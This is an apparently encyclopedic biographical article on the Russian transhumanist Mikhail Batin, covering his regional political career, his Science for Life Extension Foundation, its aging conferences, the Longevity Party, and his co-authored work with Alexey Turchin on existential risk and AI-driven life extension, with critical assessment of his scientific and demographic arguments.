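# Mikhail Batin: Russian transhumanist and founder of the Science for Life Extension Foundation

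## From Kostroma politics to the campaign against aging, 1995–2007

Mikhail Batin (born 1972) is a Russian businessman and former regional politician who became one of his country's best-known campaigners against aging. He founded the Science for Life Extension Foundation, later co-founded the nonprofit Open Longevity, and wrote with Alexey Turchin on immortality, catastrophe and artificial intelligence. In its profile *Mikhail Batin's Crusade Against Aging*, the longevity organisation Lifespan.io distinguishes him, as an activist, from the scientists, entrepreneurs and enthusiasts who make up most of the field. He came to the subject through politics in Kostroma, a region northeast of Moscow. Much of what follows relies on his own account.

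### The ideas he took up

Transhumanism is the view that people should use science and technology to extend human abilities and lifespan beyond present biological limits. Batin defined it similarly in *For prolonging life!*, a 2014 Gazeta.Ru interview, and called the fight against death "a fight against absolute evil". Radical life extension, the part of transhumanism that concerns him most, means lengthening healthy human life far beyond today's maximum. Immortalists go further and hold that humanity should overcome death itself, and that science can do it.

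Batin draws on Russian cosmism, an older Russian version of these ideas that goes back to Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903). The wider public hardly knew Fedorov, but Tolstoy respected him and Dostoevsky said he agreed with him. Fedorov called his teaching the philosophy of the common task, or "common cause". Batin summarizes it in *Лекарства от старости* ("Medicines for Old Age", 2007) as a call for humanity to unite against two shared enemies, death and the destructive forces of nature. Humanity should also learn to steer its own evolution, settle space, and bring back to life every generation that has died.

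Fedorov distrusted machines as the main means to this, because a microscope leaves the eye as weak as before. He wanted people to apply to their own bodies the ingenuity they apply to instruments. Transhumanists now want something similar, although admirers such as the philosopher Vladimir Solovyov saw Fedorov's project as an advance in Christianity. Batin does not ask the Russian state to resurrect ancestors. He keeps Fedorov's political belief that a society with one aim and one enemy can achieve almost anything, and he offers the defeat of aging as the "national idea" that Russians of the 2000s complained of lacking.

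### A career in Kostroma

Short biographies of Batin outline his early career. He graduated from Kostroma State University, set up the consultancy United Consultants FDP in 1995 and ran it until 2002, then chaired the board of a group of companies for two years. In 2004 he won a seat in the Kostroma regional Duma, the local parliament, and took charge of its social policy commission. From 2005 to 2008 he chaired the region's trade union federation. Someone close to him appears to have contributed to at least one of these biographies, so this account may be little more than his own version. In interviews he has mentioned the Duma and its social policy committee, and has spoken about business in general terms.

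Biographies of Batin date his election to the Kostroma Oblast Duma to 2004. The encyclopedia entry *Kostroma Oblast Duma* lists an election in 2005, and deputies now serve five-year terms. Batin presumably won his seat in a by-election, unless the biographies are off by a year.

The 2005 Kostroma election also involved a dispute, after the Party of Pensioners lost its place on the ballot. According to Seniors World Chronicle's *Ever-young communists* (2008), the factory owner Valery Gartung took over the party in January 2004 and made it one of the country's most effective electoral organisations, then in 2005 appealed to public anger at the government's replacement of Soviet-era benefits with cash. Radio Svoboda covered the Kostroma dispute in a programme that biographical pages list among Batin's interviews. There is no firmer evidence of his involvement, and he may have been a candidate,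 an ally or only a commentator.

### Two accounts of a conversion

Batin has explained at least twice how he moved from regional politics to aging. When Gazeta.Ru asked him in 2014 what had led him to it, he answered, "A rational view of the world." He had run social projects while in business, and when he looked at the people of the Kostroma region, his own people, he concluded that changing the governor might not help most of them. He said aging had already almost killed them, and early, and only a fight against aging and death could give them a new chance.

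*Mikhail Batin's Crusade Against Aging*, which appears to date from 2022 or 2023 based on the age it gives him, quotes Batin as saying that "it all began in 1999" with social projects. He had trained as a social worker, headed the Duma's social policy committee and worked a good deal with gifted children. The biographies list a governor's award for his work in out-of-school education, which is consistent with this account. At some point he realized that however well such work went, everyone would still become frail and die, governors and farmers alike. At about the same time, he began to hear of scientific work suggesting that researchers could eventually solve the problem of aging.

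In both accounts, Batin reasons his way to the cause from social work, having decided that aging limits whatever good a politician can do, and the governor serves as an example of a man whose power makes no difference. Only the later account includes the science as a cause. Without it, the story explains why a regional deputy might despair but not why he would start a campaign. Neither account dates the change of mind. His social projects began in 1999 and his first dated public campaign on aging came in 2007, so he could have changed his mind at any time in those eight years, for much of which he carried on with ordinary business and politics.

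### The Society for Life Extension

Batin says that he meant from the beginning to use political instruments. In 2007, by his account in *Mikhail Batin's Crusade Against Aging*, he created the Society for Life Extension, which held rallies and got up petitions to put life extension on the political agenda. "Eventually, we secured support from the regional government," he adds, without naming the region or saying what the support consisted of. (He later judged that Russian politics had closed to this sort of pressure from below.)

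His book of the same year describes something very similar. Batin holds up "For Increasing Life Expectancy", a public organisation in Yaroslavl, the region next to Kostroma, as a model. Its members, from students to pensioners, put on lectures with leading specialists, rallied in support of Russian science and picketed firms that made unhealthy goods. They also ran sports days and family festivals. In 2007 they collected 39,000 signatures in the region for a letter to President Vladimir Putin about the poor state of science and medical care and the level of alcoholism.

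The letter asked the president to treat life expectancy as the main criterion for judging state bodies. Batin has a chapter heading with almost the same wording. The group may well be his Society under another name, since the year, methods and demand all match, but he writes about it as an outsider and does not say who founded it. If they are the same, the 39,000 signatures are the best available measure of the campaign's reach.

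### *Medicines for Old Age*

*Лекарства от старости* is an illustrated book of about sixty pages for people who have never thought about the subject, and it includes yes-or-no questions for the reader. The cover carries the question of whether a person can live to 200 and a promise of "arguments of scientific immortalism".

The book starts with the demographic case, whose best-known figures come from a foreword by Nikolai Zhuravlev, chairman of Sovcombank, which supported the publication. Zhuravlev writes that Russian men live 58 years on average and women 72, about 15 years less than Europeans, and that the population could shrink by a fifth by 2020. He places the book alongside the health programmes of the government and the ruling party, United Russia, and does not mention immortality.

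Batin argues that most people live by a "deathist" philosophy, which treats death as the logical continuation of life, and so they neglect their health and avoid thinking about the future. He says that diseases caused by aging kill 100,000 people a day, though he also gives a figure of 30 million a year, which is about 82,000 a day. In his view, people band together against wars and epidemics that kill far fewer, but not against aging, because they believe that nothing can be done or expect somebody else to do it.

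He then argues that life itself is the basic meaning of life, because people find meaning in family, work, love or money, and all of these presuppose being alive. He defines immortalism as a "new humanistic doctrine" that makes human life the highest value and its radical extension the main task. Despite the name, this definition does not promise that anyone will live forever. He closes by arguing that we lose nothing by looking for a medicine against old age and lose everything by doing nothing.

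Batin uses the historical chapter to show that the wager has become a good one. He covers Taoists, alchemists, Francis Bacon and the biologist Ilya Mechnikov, who coined the word "gerontology" in 1903, and he includes the failures. In 1889 the physiologist Charles Brown-Séquard, aged 71, announced that injections of extracts from animal testicles had made him 30 years younger, and bounded up to the lectern to prove it. The effect soon wore off, and he died five years later. Batin thinks these people had the right aim but lacked the knowledge of molecules and cells needed to reach it. He even considers the alchemists' starting assumptions essentially correct.

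Molecular biology was to supply what they lacked. The scientific chapters cover genetic diagnosis, drug design, gene and cell therapy, and growing organs. They also give a seven-part plan for repairing the damage of aging, which matches the programme of the English gerontologist Aubrey de Grey. For readers who will not live to see the results, the book offers cryonics, the preservation of people at very low temperature after legal death in the hope of later revival. Batin puts the technology for revival at least 50 to 100 years away and says only a small part of the scientific community takes the idea seriously.

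The last chapter turns to the state. Russian science, Batin writes, had lost about 200,000 researchers to emigration since 1990, and the scientists who worked on aging lived off private patrons. The metals magnate Oleg Deripaska paid for the work of the biochemist Vladimir Skulachev, and a foundation set up by Dmitry Zimin, a founder of the mobile operator VimpelCom, had funded a Moscow laboratory on the molecular mechanisms of aging. Batin thought patronage too small for a breakthrough and wanted a National Programme for the Study of the Mechanisms of Aging. His route to it has two stages, after a campaign to win over public opinion:

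- First, campaigners get research on life extension into the state academies' five-year plan for basic science. Better still, they win a separate state order that any laboratory can bid for, so that the academies do not keep a monopoly on the money.
- Then they press for the National Programme itself, with a budget from the state and places for public and private laboratories. Batin wanted these to compete as the two Soviet nuclear weapons centres, Chelyabinsk-70 and Arzamas-16, had done.

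The programme would also need Russian scientists working abroad, and he proposed to bring them home by offering housing, modern laboratories and decent pay. As a benchmark for its ambition, he cited nanotechnology, for which the government had set aside about 180 billion roubles in 2008, almost as much as for all other Russian science.

### Does the demographic case support the research?

The argument is weak where it moves from early death in Russia to a programme on the mechanisms of aging. By the foreword's figures, Russian men live 19 years less than the 77 Batin gives for Swiss men, and Russian women live 11 years less than the 83 for Swiss women. But the Swiss also age, and in 2007 they had no drug against aging, so progress in aging research did not cause the difference between the two countries. The 14-year gap between Russian men and women also suggests other causes.

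Batin lists what makes up the difference just after his plan for the state. Heart and vascular diseases kill about 1.3 million of the 2.5 million Russians who die each year, three times the average European rate. Cancer kills almost 300,000, and alcohol poisoning alone kills about 40,000. Only 37 percent of Russians with high blood pressure know they have it. Here he gives the conventional advice to get regular check-ups, eat less salt and not smoke.

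In a chapter heading, Batin promises 8 to 10 more years of average life from preventing heart disease and cancer. In the text below it, he promises 10 to 15 from tackling the main causes of death. The larger figure may include alcohol and injuries, but he shows no calculation for either figure. He puts the life expectancy gap with developed countries at 15 to 20 years. His lower estimate would close at least two fifths of that gap, and the higher one might close all of it, without any discovery about why people age. Batin wants a minister's job to depend on life expectancy, and such a minister would do best to start by reducing high blood pressure and drinking.

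The book does contain a reply, a quotation from Skulachev, who regards old age as a disease and expects that curing it would also cure cancer and heart attacks. Both become much more common with age, so this is a serious argument for the research. But it applies equally in Switzerland and cannot explain why Russians die sooner. The book therefore combines a public health programme that the Russian figures support with a research programme that depends on Batin's moral argument and his confidence in biology. Batin himself calls prevention an "unconditional priority". The need for prevention is also a problem for the wager, because money spent on aging research costs nothing only if it could not have paid for blood pressure tablets.

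On 8 February 2008 Putin set a national target, telling the State Council that average life expectancy should reach 75 by 2020. *Профилактика возрастной патологии и ускоренного старения, снижение преждевременной смертности от биологических причин* (2011), the Saint Petersburg Institute of Bioregulation and Gerontology's programme for preventing age-related disease, opens with his words. Batin pursued research on aging through his own organisation, the Science for Life Extension Foundation, and a campaign called "Science Against Aging". According to Fight Aging!'s *Science Against Aging*, the campaign made it possible for de Grey to lecture in Moscow.

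## The Science for Life Extension Foundation and the Russian movement, 2008–2014

Batin founded the Science for Life Extension Foundation in 2008, according to his Lifespan.io author page, *Mikhail Batin*. Lifespan.io's *Building Support for the War Against Aging* says the foundation's original mission was to support research on extending life. The foundation later described its main goal as making radical life extension a global initiative. Its aims, reproduced in Live Forever Club's *Science for Life Extension Foundation*, include raising money for sciences from genetics to regenerative medicine and "creating a demand for a cure against aging". Batin needed that demand because he expected the state to fund a breakthrough only after a public campaign, and he had argued in 2007 that private patrons could not pay for one.

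### A research plan and its price

The foundation's first large project was "Science Against Aging", a written research programme that set tasks for different scientific disciplines in the study of aging and shared its name with the foundation's campaign. Batin presented it to politicians, businessmen and designers at a charity evening in a Moscow café on 17 April 2009, according to the foundation's account, translated in Longevity Science Blog's *News from the 'Science for Life Extension' Foundation* (2009). The foundation had been working on the programme for a year, with contributions from researchers in Russia and abroad. A second working version had come out in February, and the foundation planned to take the next to the International Congress of Gerontology and Geriatrics in Paris. Batin wanted the finished text to guide governments as well as laboratories.

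He said the first phase, drafting the programme, would cost ten million roubles, roughly 300,000 dollars at the time. The research itself would have cost far more. The foundation had three million roubles and asked investors for the other seven. There is no record of whether they paid, or of who had given the foundation its three million.

Established scientists supported the plan. Vladimir Skulachev came to the café, as did Leonid Gavrilov and Natalia Gavrilova, who apply reliability theory, the mathematics of how machines fail, to human aging. Fight Aging!'s *Update on the Science Against Aging Initiative* lists all three on the foundation's scientific advisory council, together with Aubrey de Grey.

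One reader of the translated announcement found it ironic that the plan came from a country whose men died so young, and complained that the foundation ignored this. Another replied that "you can't fight for two causes at once". Batin had tried to do so in his 2007 book, which combined blood pressure checks with molecular biology. In an article on the foundation's website, which Fight Aging! quotes in machine translation, he connected the two causes differently. He asked why people do not learn new professions, defend their rights or try to be happier, and answered that they lack the strength because they are aging. Aging can be only part of the explanation, since many 25-year-olds do none of these things either.

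The foundation's spending is harder to trace. Lifespan.io credits Batin with grants, crowdfunding, several laboratory projects, books, art projects and videos, but gives no recipients or sums. Russian state funding for aging research later increased. The Russian Science Foundation, a state body set up in 2013, supported 43 projects on aging in 2021–2025, up from seven in the previous five years, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Boosts Funding for Aging and Longevity Research as Putin Ponders Immortality* (2025), which relies on Novaya Gazeta Europe. Its main grants are worth 4 to 7 million roubles a year. The increase came more than a decade after Batin's plan, so attributing it to the plan would require further evidence.

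### Colleagues and neighbours

Danila Medvedev, a former financial analyst, was the foundation's vice-president and chief planning officer in 2008–2009. By then, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Danila Medvedev*, he had translated an introduction to transhumanism into Russian (2002), co-founded the Russian Transhumanist Movement (2004) and helped found the cryonics company KrioRus (2005). When he started, a search for "transhumanism" in Russian returned three results, all irrelevant.

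English-speaking readers learned much of what they knew about the foundation from its programme coordinator, Maria Konovalenko, a molecular biophysicist who received her master's degree from the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology in 2009. Lifeboat Foundation's *Maria Konovalenko, M.Sc.* lists her articles, which range from limb regeneration in salamanders to the research needed to combat aging. Yuri Deigin, a drug-development executive, became vice-president in 2013. Lifeboat Foundation's *Yuri Deigin* describes his job as persuading the public that aging is a curable disease. He also sought public hearings on adding aging to ICD-11, the World Health Organization's latest catalogue of diseases.

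Batin's foundation worked on keeping the existing body young, while other Russian groups took different approaches. The Russian Transhumanist Movement promoted transhumanist ideas in general. KrioRus froze people after they died, and kept costs low by relying mostly on volunteers and storing its patients in two insulated vats on a dacha plot outside Moscow. The businessman Dmitry Itskov founded the 2045 Initiative in February 2011 to move human personality out of the body. His timetable began with a robot "avatar" controlled by a person's thoughts by 2020 and a living brain inside a robot by 2025, and ended with holographic bodies by 2045. The 2020 and 2025 dates have passed, and neither goal was met.

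The Harvard anthropologist Anya Bernstein describes these circles from outside in *The Future of Immortality* (2019). Her subjects include the owners of a small cryonics company, scientists who study aging, and believers in Fedorov's ideas. These groups overlapped in Batin's work. His 2007 book recommended cryonics, his vice-president had helped found KrioRus, and the programme of his 2014 conference included organ freezing.

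Bernstein's book opens with a Rally for Radical Life Extension in 2012, when a few dozen people gathered at Moscow's statue of Karl Marx with signs such as "I Want to Be a GMO". *The Collective Body*, The Nation's review of the book, reports that the Cosmist leader Anastasia Gacheva told the crowd that communism had failed because nobody can make mortal people happy. Valerija Pride, the director of KrioRus, spoke next. Batin had organised rallies in 2007, but the review does not connect him with this one.

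### The conferences in Moscow and Sochi

The foundation's best-documented work is the "Genetics of Aging and Longevity" conferences, which took place every two years. The Kurzweil Library's *3rd International Conference on Genetics of Aging and Longevity* (2014) describes the Sochi meeting as the fourth in the series and the third international one.

The foundation worked with the Gerontological Society of the Russian Academy of Sciences and the European branch of the international gerontological association on the Moscow meeting of 22–25 April 2012. More than 250 researchers from 27 countries attended, according to *The Second International Conference "Genetics of Aging and Longevity"* (Anisimov et al., 2012). A photo caption in the same report names Batin as co-chair of the organising committee with Alexey Moskalev, a biologist at the academy's Komi Science Centre. The goal was to identify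 the most promising lines of research, including longevity genes, drugs that slow aging, and markers of biological age, which measure how far a body has aged.

The results were often less encouraging than the organisers' slogans. The oncologist Vladimir Anisimov asked in his title whether a medicine against aging already existed. He reported that metformin, a diabetes drug, lengthened the average lifespan of female mice of one strain by 14 percent if treatment began at three months of age, but had no effect if it began at 15 months. It shortened the lifespan of males of another strain by 13 percent. Anatoly Yashin of Duke University said that attempts to confirm earlier links between particular genes and human lifespan had mostly failed.

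Suresh Rattan of Aarhus University objected to the slogans themselves. He argued that bodies age because they maintain themselves imperfectly and that there is no "enemy within", so researchers should stop talking about a "war against ageing" and aim for healthy aging.

Batin had just told the *Moscow News* the opposite. In the extracts that Fight Aging!'s *An Interview with Michael Batin* translates, he says the goal is victory over aging and agrees that this ultimately means immortality. He thought a "megaproject" on the scale of the American moon programme could raise life expectancy to 150 within ten years. The project would search systematically for the causes of aging, since he did not believe in a miracle pill. It did not happen in those ten years, so his forecast, which depended on the money, was never tested. He offered no calculation for the figure of 150.

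The Sochi conference ran from 6 to 10 April 2014, with 50 talks, 46 posters and four round tables, one of them about attracting venture capital. Reports of its size differ. *There Are Many Ways to Fight Aging*, by Belikov, Shaposhnikov and Moskalev, counts over 300 delegates from 18 countries. Konovalenko's account, quoted in Fight Aging!'s *A Report from the Third International Conference on Genetics of Aging*, gives more than 200 participants, and *Proceedings of the 3rd International Conference on Genetics of Aging and Longevity* gives 31 countries. Konovalenko's *Third International "Genetics of Aging and Longevity" Conference* (2014) gives 19 countries, but her list includes Israel twice. Without the repetition, it matches the list of 18.

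The speakers included several leaders of the field. Michael Petrascheck of the Scripps Research Institute had found 57 compounds that lengthen the life of the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a standard laboratory animal. Brian Kennedy, president of the Buck Institute in California, spoke about separating the benefits of the drug rapamycin from its side effects. Greg Fahy described progress and unsolved problems in preserving organs at low temperature.

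Before the meeting, Batin told Gazeta.Ru that one of its "super-tasks" was to get aging recognised as a disease, and that the main one was to bring the fight against aging into the scientific and public mainstream. He expected the turning point to come that April. *The Conference "Genetics of Aging and Longevity" Has Started Its Work* (Grebennikova, 2014) quotes the organisers' announcement, which said that many researchers already considered aging "a deadly disease".

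The participants signed an open letter asking the World Health Organization to collect and combine worldwide data on age-related diseases. As both conference reports describe it, the letter did not ask for aging itself to count as a disease. Batin had predicted that one letter would not be enough, and this one asked for much less than he wanted. The lasting products of the two meetings are scientific. Pasyukova and Moskalev collected work from the Moscow meeting in *Papers of the Conference on Genetics of Aging and Longevity 2012*, and the Sochi proceedings followed in 2016 with 13 articles. Moskalev also credited the Sochi meeting with starting new research collaborations.

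### The Longevity Party

Batin returned to politics between the two conferences. On 19 July 2012, he and nine others met in Moscow to start a Longevity Party. The group included the writer Leonid Kaganov, the activist Elena Milova and Alexey Turchin, who had joined Batin's circle in 2010. In *Russians Create the "Longevity Party"*, Konovalenko (2012) called the party "100% transhumanist" and wrote that people had never before formed a political movement to express their wish to live longer. Batin's Society for Life Extension had come close to being such a movement five years earlier, with its rallies and petitions.

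The party planned to press the authorities for more research funding. To register, it needed a programme, a founding meeting and at least two representatives in each of 42 Russian regions. That meant at least 84 people, more than eight times the number who had met in Moscow. Itskov's supporters were also planning a party, as the title of Fight Aging!'s *A Political Party for the 2045 Initiative* indicates, and both parties would have drawn on the same small public.

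Ilia Stambler, an Israeli historian of life extension whom Pellissier (2013) introduces as the party's co-founder with Konovalenko, gave the fullest defence of the idea. He thought that a party could involve far more people than an academic society and could push other parties to take up the issue. He answered the objection that a single-issue party cannot compete by saying that life "is not a single issue", since one can judge any policy by whether it lengthens or shortens lives. He was less convincing on possible quarrels between supporters of state programmes and supporters of free enterprise, because he simply trusted the common goal to reconcile them. He admitted that most of those involved were amateurs in politics, and could not say when or where a longevity party would first register.

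The Russian party does not appear to have registered. Its supporters abroad turned it into an organization that was easier to run, the International Longevity Alliance. Hevok (2013) describes the Alliance as "formerly Longevity Party" and claims it had over 5,000 members in 35 countries. Fight Aging!'s *The International Longevity Alliance* (2012) reports that activists had started groups in more than 30 countries and were seeking registration as a non-governmental association. Advocates elsewhere in Europe later formed their own longevity parties.

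### The case for combining interventions

Batin set out his scientific strategy most fully in his April 2014 interview with Gazeta.Ru. He said people age slowly because their bodies repair themselves well. He suggested that strengthening this repair by another 10 percent might be enough to stop aging, as he believed had happened in the naked mole rat, a mouse-sized rodent that can live for more than 30 years. He gave no basis for the 10 percent figure. Researchers already knew of about 100 genes associated with longevity, and he wanted them to test these genes individually and in combination.

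His main evidence came from nematodes. He said that inhibiting the worm's insulin-like signalling doubles its lifespan, and that inhibiting TOR, a protein that helps cells respond to nutrients, adds 30 percent. Researchers at the Buck Institute had done both at once, and the worms lived five times as long.

Those figures are accurate. The Buck Institute gave the same ones when it announced the result in December 2013. If the two effects simply added up, the worms should have lived 130 percent longer, or 2.3 times as long as normal. Even if the effects multiplied, the result would have been only 2.6 times. In *Germline signaling mediates the synergistically prolonged longevity produced by double mutations*, Chen, Li and colleagues report a "nearly 5-fold increase", much greater than the sum of the single mutations. The Buck scientists explained the surplus by a feedback loop in which each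 change reinforces the other. (In *More details on 500% lifespan extension highlight Buck's role*, the institute later compared the result to a human life of 400 to 500 years, which fits five times the normal span. An extension of 500 percent would mean six times.)

Batin did not mention that the worms had carried the mutations from the start of life, so nobody had treated a normal adult. He also left out that the second mutation was in RSKS-1, a protein through which TOR acts, and that its effect varies more than a single figure of 30 percent suggests. According to *A mutation that alters the 255th glutamate to lysine in RSKS-1/S6 kinase*, the lifespans of RSKS-1 mutants in earlier studies vary and depend heavily on conditions such as temperature.

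His other example was the work of the Spanish biologist Maria Blasco, who gave adult mice an extra gene for telomerase. This enzyme rebuilds telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes, which shorten with age. Batin said mice treated at one year lived 20 percent longer and those treated at two years 10 percent longer. *Unlocking longevity*, a later review, gives increases in median lifespan of 24 and 13 percent, which Batin had rounded down.

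### Why the gains may not carry over to humans

Altering the same pathways extends life much less in mammals. Rapamycin, which inhibits TOR, lengthens the lives of female mice by 14 to 26 percent and of males by 9 to 23 percent, according to *Longevity cosmeceuticals as the next frontier in cosmetic innovation*. At Batin's Moscow conference, Andrzej Bartke of Southern Illinois University reported gains of up to 60 percent in mice with defects in growth hormone, which is closely tied to insulin-like signalling. Even that is far from a doubling, let alone a fivefold increase. Humans already live about thirty times as long as mice. Batin's remark that people repair themselves efficiently therefore also counts against him, because a change that helps a short-lived animal may do something that human bodies already do.

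Age at treatment matters too. The benefit of telomerase fell by almost half when treatment began at two years instead of one, and Anisimov's metformin no longer worked in mice that started it late. A drug for people who are already old would have to do better, and there is some evidence that this is possible. *A review of the biomedical innovations for healthy longevity* summarises a talk in which Matt Kaeberlein of the University of Washington reported that a short course of rapamycin raised the life expectancy of middle-aged mice by more than 50 percent. He also said that important questions remained about using such drugs against human aging, including the dose and length of treatment.

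Most adult cells in mice and humans do not make telomerase, while most cancer cells switch it back on, which lets them keep dividing. *AAV9-mediated telomerase activation does not accelerate tumorigenesis* explains that this has led to the idea that the body suppresses the enzyme as a defence against tumours, although very short telomeres can also promote cancer. Telomeres shorten about a hundred times faster in mouse blood cells than in human ones, so mice may benefit more from repairing them. *Unlocking longevity* says that researchers have not tested direct telomerase gene therapy in humans, because of safety and ethical concerns, unknown long-term effects and the difficulty of delivering it.

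None of this refutes Batin's proposal to run the experiments. The worm result is a good reason to run them, since nobody could have predicted it from the single mutations. The difficulty is the number of experiments, because a hundred genes make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. A laboratory can test many combinations in worms, which live for a few weeks, but far fewer in mice, which live for two or three years. Batin later supported experiments in fruit flies, whose lifespan falls between the two.

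### Overpopulation and people who do not want to live longer

Gazeta.Ru also put the usual objections to him, including overpopulation. Batin complained that people who raised it "just troll me endlessly". He thought they did not care about it, especially in a country with a shrinking population, and brought it up to avoid thinking about death. This may be true of some of them, but it does not answer the objection. His answer was that knowledge is the most important resource. He said that oil was useless until people learned to use it, that solar energy would come next, and that with enough knowledge people could grow food in a desert. Like Fedorov, he suggested that people could find living space in outer space. He did not estimate how fast a population without aging would grow, or say whether knowledge would grow fast enough to support it.

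Earlier, the interviewer had mentioned a survey in which most Americans wanted to live to 80 or 90 and few to 120. Batin replied that people want what others around them want, and that they imagine spending the extra years in bed. He said everyone would use a cure for old age if one existed. His plan was to lengthen life by any available means and use the added time to find ways to become younger. This is the reasoning behind longevity escape velocity, the point at which remaining life expectancy grows by at least a year for each year that passes.

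Batin wanted to live forever. Stambler, his ally in the party, considered immortality logically impossible, because nobody can ever say that they have finished living forever, just as nobody can finish counting to infinity. Batin would not force a longer life on anyone, and said that a person who insists on growing old and dying has made "his choice". But his megaproject would need public money, some of it from people who had made that choice.

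## Books and papers with Alexey Turchin on immortality, catastrophe and AI, 2010–2021

Batin's closest co-author on the distant future has been Alexey Turchin, who writes about the risk of human extinction and the possibility of immortality. Turchin was born in Moscow in 1973, studied physics and art history at Moscow State University and has been active in the Russian transhumanist movement since 2007, according to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Alexei Turchin*. He began working at the Science for Life Extension Foundation in 2010, according to the Arch Mission Foundation's *Alexey Turchin*. By then he had published *Structure of the global catastrophe* (2008), a book on the risks of extinction in this century.

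### Existential risk at an anti-aging foundation

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future. Turchin approaches both existential risk and personal death with a series of fallbacks. For the individual, Plan A is to defeat aging and Plan B is cryonics. Plan C is "digital immortality", recording so much about a person that a future AI could rebuild them, and Plan D relies on the speculation that some version of each person survives in a multiverse. For humanity, Turchin proposes in *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018) to prevent a catastrophe if possible, survive it in refuges if not, and failing that leave records, perhaps on the Moon, from which a later civilization might revive humans.

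*Global catastrophic and existential risks communication scale* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) proposes a six-level colour code, modelled on the Torino scale for asteroids and based on how likely each danger is over the next century. It rates AI red; full-scale nuclear war, synthetic biology and nanotechnology orange; natural pandemics and global warming yellow; and asteroids green. Both this paper and the one Turchin wrote alone, in which he calls AI the biggest existential risk, list the foundation as his affiliation. That doesn't show that Batin agreed with the ranking, but he and Turchin co-wrote two works that deal with immortality and catastrophe together.

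### *Futurology*

The first is *Futurology. XXI Century: Immortality or Global Catastrophe* (2012), a large-format book of 263 pages. Batin and Turchin argue in it that humanity faces these two outcomes because of rapid technological progress, that the choice between them may come this century, and that each of us is responsible for which one we get. Turchin later explained that he expects nanotechnology, biotechnology and strong AI to mature in the twenty-first century because they are developing exponentially, and that he thinks they could bring either radical life extension or complete extinction.

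The title leaves out a third possible future, in which progress slows and people keep aging and dying but the world survives. The two outcomes it names are also less opposed than the "or" suggests. A global catastrophe would end the search for immortality, and even people who had stopped aging could die in a nuclear war. Anyone who wants to live forever therefore has a selfish reason to work on preventing catastrophes, which may be the best argument for covering both subjects in one book.

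Batin and Turchin wrote it to push readers into action, as Batin had done in 2007. They call for practical steps towards extending life and preventing a catastrophe, including some that people can take now. In his 2018 paper, Turchin describes the kind of sequence he has in mind for preventing a catastrophe. Researchers first work out the nature of the risks, then campaigners promote a plan and raise money for it. Next come measures that existing technology allows, such as bans and video surveillance. More advanced defences follow, though he warns that these may be dangerous themselves.

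### What each stage of AI would add to life

Five years later the two men turned to AI as a means of life extension. *Artificial Intelligence in Life Extension* (2017), published in the journal *Informatica*, divides the future of AI into three stages. Batin and Turchin wrote it with Sergey Markov of a Moscow company called ActiveBusinessCollection, Alisa Zhila of IBM Watson, and David Denkenberger, a researcher on global catastrophes. The five complain that other writers on benevolent AI skip straight to superintelligence, and they ask what people should do in the meantime.

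Narrow AI, the first stage, beats humans at one specific task. The authors think it would be most useful for finding combinations of geroprotectors, drugs meant to slow aging. Most such drugs lengthen a mouse's life by only 10 to 15 percent, and they guess at about 5 percent for humans. Several together might do more, but testing every combination at a single dose per drug takes 1,024 experiments for 10 drugs and over a million for 20. They hope the method behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, can help. It uses a neural network trained on past games to pick out promising moves.

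The comparison is only partly convincing. AlphaGo could learn from a huge number of games, whereas each lifespan experiment in mice takes years, and the authors report that campaigners had failed to fund a test of even one combination. The authors suggest training the network on the known properties of chemicals instead. That could shorten the list of candidates, but someone would still have to test them.

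Biomarkers of aging, which predict how long an organism has left to live, would make the tests quicker because researchers could see whether a drug works before all the participants die. A good biomarker should be connected to a cause of death and should improve if aging is reversed. Blood pressure is a better biomarker than grey hair, because dyeing hair doesn't extend life.

To show how much is at stake, the authors calculate how long people would live if they did not age. They assume that adults would have the same yearly risk of death as a ten-year-old American girl, 0.000084, and arrive at 5,925 years. The average at that risk would be about 11,900 years, so they seem to have halved it.

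The second stage is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which performs at about human level on most intellectual tasks. It would give everyone a robot physician that reads their biomarkers, adjusts their treatment daily and orders the pills. "Artificial scientists" would form hypotheses, run experiments and write papers with less and less human help. Tiny devices in the blood would first monitor for disease, then help treat it, and later repair the body continuously.

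The authors also describe how humans themselves might become the superintelligence. The process starts with patient organisations for people who want to fight aging, such as Open Longevity. Members would share data and support each other's trials. Later they would connect their brains directly, with an AI "firewall" to control what each person shares, and finally merge with computers. The authors call this network of self-improving humans the "Upgrade Net".

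At the third stage, superintelligence surpasses humans in every intellectual respect. Nanomachines could then replace the body's cells within hours or weeks, and people could upload their minds to computers and keep backups. The authors concede that consciousness may depend on something physical, such as a quantum process, in which case an upload would need special hardware. They expect superintelligence to revive the roughly 250 people then in cryonic storage and even to reconstruct everyone who ever lived, by simulating the past. Turchin presented this idea to Mormon transhumanists in a 2019 talk as Fedorov's resurrection of the ancestors by different means.

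### Two timelines

The prospects for people alive in 2017 depended on when AGI would come. In the authors' first scenario, it comes within two decades. Most people then living could use it to extend their lives almost indefinitely, and years of slow work on geroprotectors would become obsolete before it produced results. In the second, AGI comes by the end of the century, and most people would live to see it only if "a huge effort" went into every life-extension technology available along the way. The authors don't choose between the scenarios, but they cite a poll in which AI researchers gave even odds that machines would exceed humans at every task by 2062, a date that falls between the two.

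Longevity escape velocity, Aubrey de Grey's term, connects the two eras. People would only need to survive until medicine could add a year of remaining life every year, not until superintelligence arrives. The authors loosely describe this as a rise in average life expectancy, but the relevant figure is life expectancy at a person's current age. An 80-year-old gains nothing if the average rises because fewer infants die.

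By their own numbers, someone aged 40 in 2017 would have to live to 123 to reach 2100. A drug that adds 5 percent to a life of 81 years adds about four years, so this person would need roughly nine such drugs, each adding its full effect to the others, and should have started taking them in youth. A child born in 2017 would be 83 in 2100, so one or two drugs might be enough. In the late scenario, then, geroprotectors could keep the young alive until 2100 but probably not their parents, unless a much stronger treatment appeared before then.

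As of late 2026, the early scenario looks much more plausible than the other. General-purpose AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, while no drug has yet been proven to slow human aging.

### Can AI outrun the risk of death?

Batin and colleagues also argue for optimism by comparing two growth rates. They cite an estimate that achievements in AI double every year in areas such as speech recognition and text understanding. They suggest this growth could compensate for the rise in an adult's yearly risk of dying, which doubles about every seven years. Over 21 years the risk of death rises eightfold, while anything that doubles annually grows about two million times.

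This comparison is less conclusive than it looks because it sets a probability of death against a mixture of test results, and the two have no common unit. Comparing them requires an estimate of how much a doubling of AI lowers the risk of death, and the paper does not give one.

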